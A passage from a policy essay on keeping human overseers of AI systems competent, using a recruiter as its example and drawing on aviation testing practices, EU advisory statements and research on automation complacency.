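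*L*(pair) < min(*L*(person), *L*(AI))

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) explains that this is a poor standard to use alone because it only compares the pair with the person and the AI working separately. If the person gets 48% of cases wrong, the AI 46% and the pair 44%, the pair passes despite doing hardly better than a coin toss. A pair that gets 3% wrong fails if the AI alone gets 2% wrong, even though most applicants would rather be judged by this pair than by the first.

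The average can also hide a group for whom the pair does worse, such as applicants with foreign degrees. The condition also doesn't account for the extra work an improvement may require. If the recruiter has to spend an extra week on each vacancy to avoid one error, her employer may reasonably decline.

Ferrario and colleagues would treat past success as one piece of evidence that a human-AI pair makes decisions reliably. Other evidence would include whether results stay stable after updates, whether the system measures the right thing, and whether the people are competent. This evidence is meant to help someone outside the pair, such as a patient, manager or regulator, decide whether to accept its output. A law based on this proposal would probably require the employer to record results for as long as it uses the system, the provider to report updates, and an auditor to examine both.

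However, a track record is useful only if the process that produced it continues. Ferrario and colleagues define that process by a fixed task, a fixed AI system and a fixed way of consulting it. The recruiter's assistant received a new model in October 2028, and by then she had long since changed how she consulted it. Suppose she and the assistant misjudged 4% of applicants in the first twelve months and 10% in the next six. Their average over the eighteen months would be 6%, well below their current error rate. A useful rule would therefore require recent results to be shown separately and a new record to be started after every major update.

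Such a record also has to cover the people the pair rejected, so the employer could interview two of them per vacancy, chosen at random. If 10% of rejections were mistakes, 50 interviews over 25 vacancies would find about five of them. Interviews are imperfect tests, but they would produce some evidence that doesn't depend on the scores.

### Checking the overseers

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives, and compares them to people in public office. Democracies guard against imperfect officials by limiting their terms, requiring them to give reasons and letting courts review their decisions. Laux derives six principles for human oversight from this tradition, including justification, periodic mandates and collective decisions.

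A periodic mandate would make the most difference to the recruiter. Her authority to oversee the assistant might expire after a year, and her employer would have to decide whether to renew it. Requiring her to give reasons would let a colleague see why she accepted or overruled a score, and collective decisions would bring in a second person for difficult cases. The employer would carry out most of these measures, but a legislator or standards body would have to require them, since few companies voluntarily impose such checks on their own staff.

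Checking the recruiter's work doesn't require an endless chain of reviewers, because a second reviewer can help without being infallible. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%. The benefit disappears if they miss the same errors. A colleague who has used the same assistant for as long as the recruiter may have developed the same blind spots, and one who knows that the recruiter has already approved a list may barely look at it. The second reviewer should therefore decide before seeing the recruiter's answer, and ideally without using the assistant.

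To avoid discouraging overrides, the employer could ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether the recruiter agreed with the assistant or not.

### How aviation tests people

Airport security screeners look at X-ray images of thousands of bags, nearly all of them harmless. To keep screeners alert and measure their performance, many machines use threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Whether the screener reports the threat or misses it, the software then notifies her that it was artificial.

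The EU regulates the projection of artificial threat images to airport screeners in its aviation security rules, Implementing Regulation 2015/1998. The machine must not signal that an artificial image is coming. Projected images can count as a screener's regular training if the image library is large enough and she works with the equipment for at least a third of her hours. She must renew her certification at least every three years, through an image test and an evaluation of her work. When bags arrive without interruption, she should normally look at images for no more than 20 minutes before a 10-minute break.

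Projection measures whether someone notices a known kind of threat during ordinary work. Planting threats also makes them more common, which is a good reason to use projection because people miss rare items more often. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

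Showing that projection helps screeners find real bombs is much harder, because they are so rare. Good scores also don't guarantee that the whole checkpoint works. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or weapons past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners there had worked with projected images for years. The investigators carried some of those items on their bodies, where bag X-rays could not have revealed them.

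Pilots face two other kinds of rule. Under both EU and US law, a pilot may generally carry passengers only after three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. This recent-experience rule measures how much a pilot has flown recently, not how well. Airline pilots must also pass recurrent checks, usually every six months in Europe, in which an examiner watches them handle normal flying and emergencies such as an engine failure. These checks measure how well pilots fly, but only when they know they are being watched.

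Airline flying is extremely safe, but nobody knows how much these rules contribute, since no regulator exempts a random group of pilots for comparison. The rules clearly don't preserve every skill. Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots working under them were out of practice at navigating and recalling procedures. A pilot can make the three required landings and leave nearly all the flying in between to the autopilot. In 2016 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the Federal Aviation Administration was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots fly by hand.

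| | Projected threats | Recent experience | Recurrent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they measure | Noticing a known threat during normal work | Whether the pilot has practised lately | Handling normal flying and emergencies |
| When | Throughout ordinary shifts | Past 90 days | Usually every six months at European airlines |
| Does the person know? | Only afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| Version for the recruiter | Invented applications with wrong scores | A minimum number of applications read without scores | A test against experienced recruiters |

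The recent-experience rule would be the easiest to transfer. The law could require anyone who oversees a recruitment system to have judged, say, 50 applications in the past three months without seeing the system's scores. An employer could prove this from its records without knowing which judgments were right. But the overseer could rush through all 50, so the rule would work better with an occasional test.

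Planted errors are more informative but harder to transfer from baggage screening to hiring. A gun in a bag is clearly a threat, whereas experienced recruiters often disagree about an applicant. The employer would have to use only cases on which they agree, and these are likely to be the easy ones. It would also need a fair number of cases, because a recruiter who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 60% to over 90%. At three per vacancy, planting even 20 errors would take seven vacancies.

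An invented applicant might also take a real person's place on the shortlist, a harm that a projected gun can't cause. And while projected images don't change an airport scanner, the assistant might store a note about the invented applicant or learn from the recruiter's decision, so the provider would have to keep planted cases out of both memory and training.

### The advisers' statement of November 2026

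The idea of learning from operation has some official support. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* is a joint statement of 16 November 2026 by the European Commission's chief scientific advisors and its advisory group on ethics. They argue that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice" for AI and recommend that the EU avoid weakening its existing legislation, enforce the AI Act, and make sure that regulation develops in step with the technology.

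The advisers would let lower-risk applications advance faster. Uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse would need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them, and they call for continuous monitoring, incident reporting, and learning from "failures and near misses".

Reporting near misses would also help in the recruiter's case, because the AI Act's reporting duty covers only serious incidents. A near miss would be a case where a colleague happened to catch an accountant's wrongful rejection before the email went out. If ten such cases were reported in a month, the provider and the employer could see that something was wrong while they could still correct it. But somebody has to recognise a near miss to report it, so this works only if at least one competent person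 remains in the office.

The statement is non-binding advice. It lists human agency among the things that a risk-based approach should always safeguard, along with security, fundamental rights and democratic accountability. *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from the American nonprofit DG Humana, discusses whose agency this means. Its hypothetical example is a housing clerk who has forty minutes to check a ranking of two hundred applicants, or twelve seconds each. She can move any name, but she can't see what the ranking left out, and the applicants have no way to reach her.

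Most of the four proposals would help applicants indirectly, by making the clerk or the recruiter better at her job. Only the proposal for anticipatory oversight covers in any detail whether the applicant can demand an answer, and it relies on others to secure that right.

### Certainty and cost

Companies can fairly object that they need to know in advance what the law requires. A duty that changes whenever researchers publish something new would be very hard to plan for, and a product that a provider designed carefully in 2028 might no longer comply in 2029.

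This is a good argument against open-ended duties to keep up with research, but a weak one against repeated tests. A duty to test every overseer twice a year is more certain than providers' current duty to "ensure effective oversight". Pilots, for example, know exactly when their next check is due. The legislator could fix the duty and the interval, leave the method to a technical standard, and give companies a year's notice of changes to the method. The pass mark would still be somewhat arbitrary, as it is in a driving test.

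The time and staff needed for testing are a more serious problem for small firms. If a recruiter judges 40 applications per test at three minutes each, a test takes two hours, and four tests a year take a full working day, which a large employer would hardly notice. A firm with one recruiter would also have to find the experienced panel that supplies the right answers, and it probably has nobody else who can judge accountants.

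Employers needn't each write their own test, just as airports don't each have to draw their own pictures of guns. The provider could prepare one set of invented applications and supply it to all 2,000 of its customers. The set would need to be replaced often because answers spread, and it couldn't reflect everything a particular employer wants. An independent body should also check the set, since the provider would be choosing a test that might expose flaws in its own product. EU lawmakers may still be reluctant to add a new duty, having just relaxed the one on AI literacy, partly to spare smaller companies.

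*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) argues that education would cost less in the long run than constant auditing. It proposes that schools, professional courses and lifelong learning teach people to pause, question an AI system's output and examine their own motives for using it. This would reach people who have no employer to test them. But the paper is theoretical and reports no trial, and an employer couldn't tell from a recruiter's general habits of reflection whether she can still recognise a good accountant.

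### Watching people in order to protect them

Rules that follow use over time require someone to observe the user. Mitchell and colleagues admit that their monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. If the recruiter learns that her employer counts the seconds she spends on each application, she can leave the file open without reading it.

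The privacy objection applies most strongly to continuous logging. Testing a person on forty applications every three months reveals much less about her than recording every click, and it gives better evidence of whether she can catch mistakes. The law could therefore require tests and restrict logging.

It should also limit what employers may do with the results. EU law on reporting aviation incidents protects staff from punishment for honest mistakes, though not for gross negligence, because people who expect punishment stop reporting. Similarly, a recruiter who fails a test should get practice and more time before the results affect her pay. But an employer must still be able to remove an overseer who keeps failing, just as an airline can stop a pilot from flying.

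Private users need a different solution. To test whether the man who drifted from historical novels to thrillers can still enjoy a historical novel, a provider would have to study his taste even more closely than it already does. A less intrusive option would be to give him a page showing what the assistant suggested in each of the past 24 months, so that he could see the change without anyone else having to look at his record.

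### People who choose to defer

The consultant who handed over her calendar might say that the law should stay out of this. She knows her assistant influences her and she could take back control, but she prefers not to. Requiring her to take a quarterly test of her ability to plan her own week would be absurd.

Aviation law sensibly demands more of pilots when they carry passengers. They must have made three landings in the past 90 days, but a pilot who has fallen behind can usually still fly alone to get her practice, provided her licence is valid.

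The same distinction applies to AI. The recruiter decides about people who never agreed to her relying on the assistant, so she can't waive their protection. The consultant mostly risks her own time, so the law should require only that she can see what the assistant has done and switch it off without losing her data. Mitchell and colleagues' idea of letting users choose when to see AI output also suits cases like hers.

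The line isn't perfectly clear. The consultant's brother has an interest in her calendar, though most people wouldn't want the law to enforce it. A person can also defer to a system so completely that they are no longer able to reconsider. An occasional reminder that they could do things differently would respect their choice, as long as they can turn it off.

### When an automated check does better

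The most fundamental objection to these proposals is that companies should replace human checks instead of trying to improve them. If programmers stop only about one in seven dangerous commands, and an automated check stops far more, it seems perverse to spend money on making the programmers slightly better.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that making AI aligned enough to need no oversight would require advances nobody has demonstrated, and that current laws still demand oversight. They also doubt that a perfect agent is possible, since different users want conflicting things. This answers the view that AI will soon need no checking, but not the more modest view that a machine can already do some of the checking better than a tired person. The modest view doesn't require a perfect agent, only an automated check that does better than the person it replaces, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves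 recommend automated checks for properties that require no judgement.

The modest view is right for many tasks. Many airports have partly adopted it. Their machines clear most checked luggage automatically and show a person only the bags that raise an alarm. But the person can't catch a bomb in a bag the machine has cleared, so it matters what the machine misses.

Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors and an automated check catches 90. A person who reviews everything and catches 14% of the remaining errors will find one or two. If the employer knows that the check is weak on unusual careers, and she reviews only those applications, she might find six of the ten. She also keeps practising the kind of judgement that the employer still needs. An automated check built on the same model as the assistant is particularly likely to miss the errors that the assistant makes.

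Regulators could test the person and the automated check on the same planted errors. If the check catches clearly more of them, including for small groups of applicants, the law shouldn't require a person to review each case as well. The recruiter's agency is not a good reason to keep her there, because applicants would lose jobs they should have got. People would still decide what counts as an error and answer to those who complain. They would also have to write new test cases as jobs and careers change, and judge which of the invented accountants in those cases deserve an interview.
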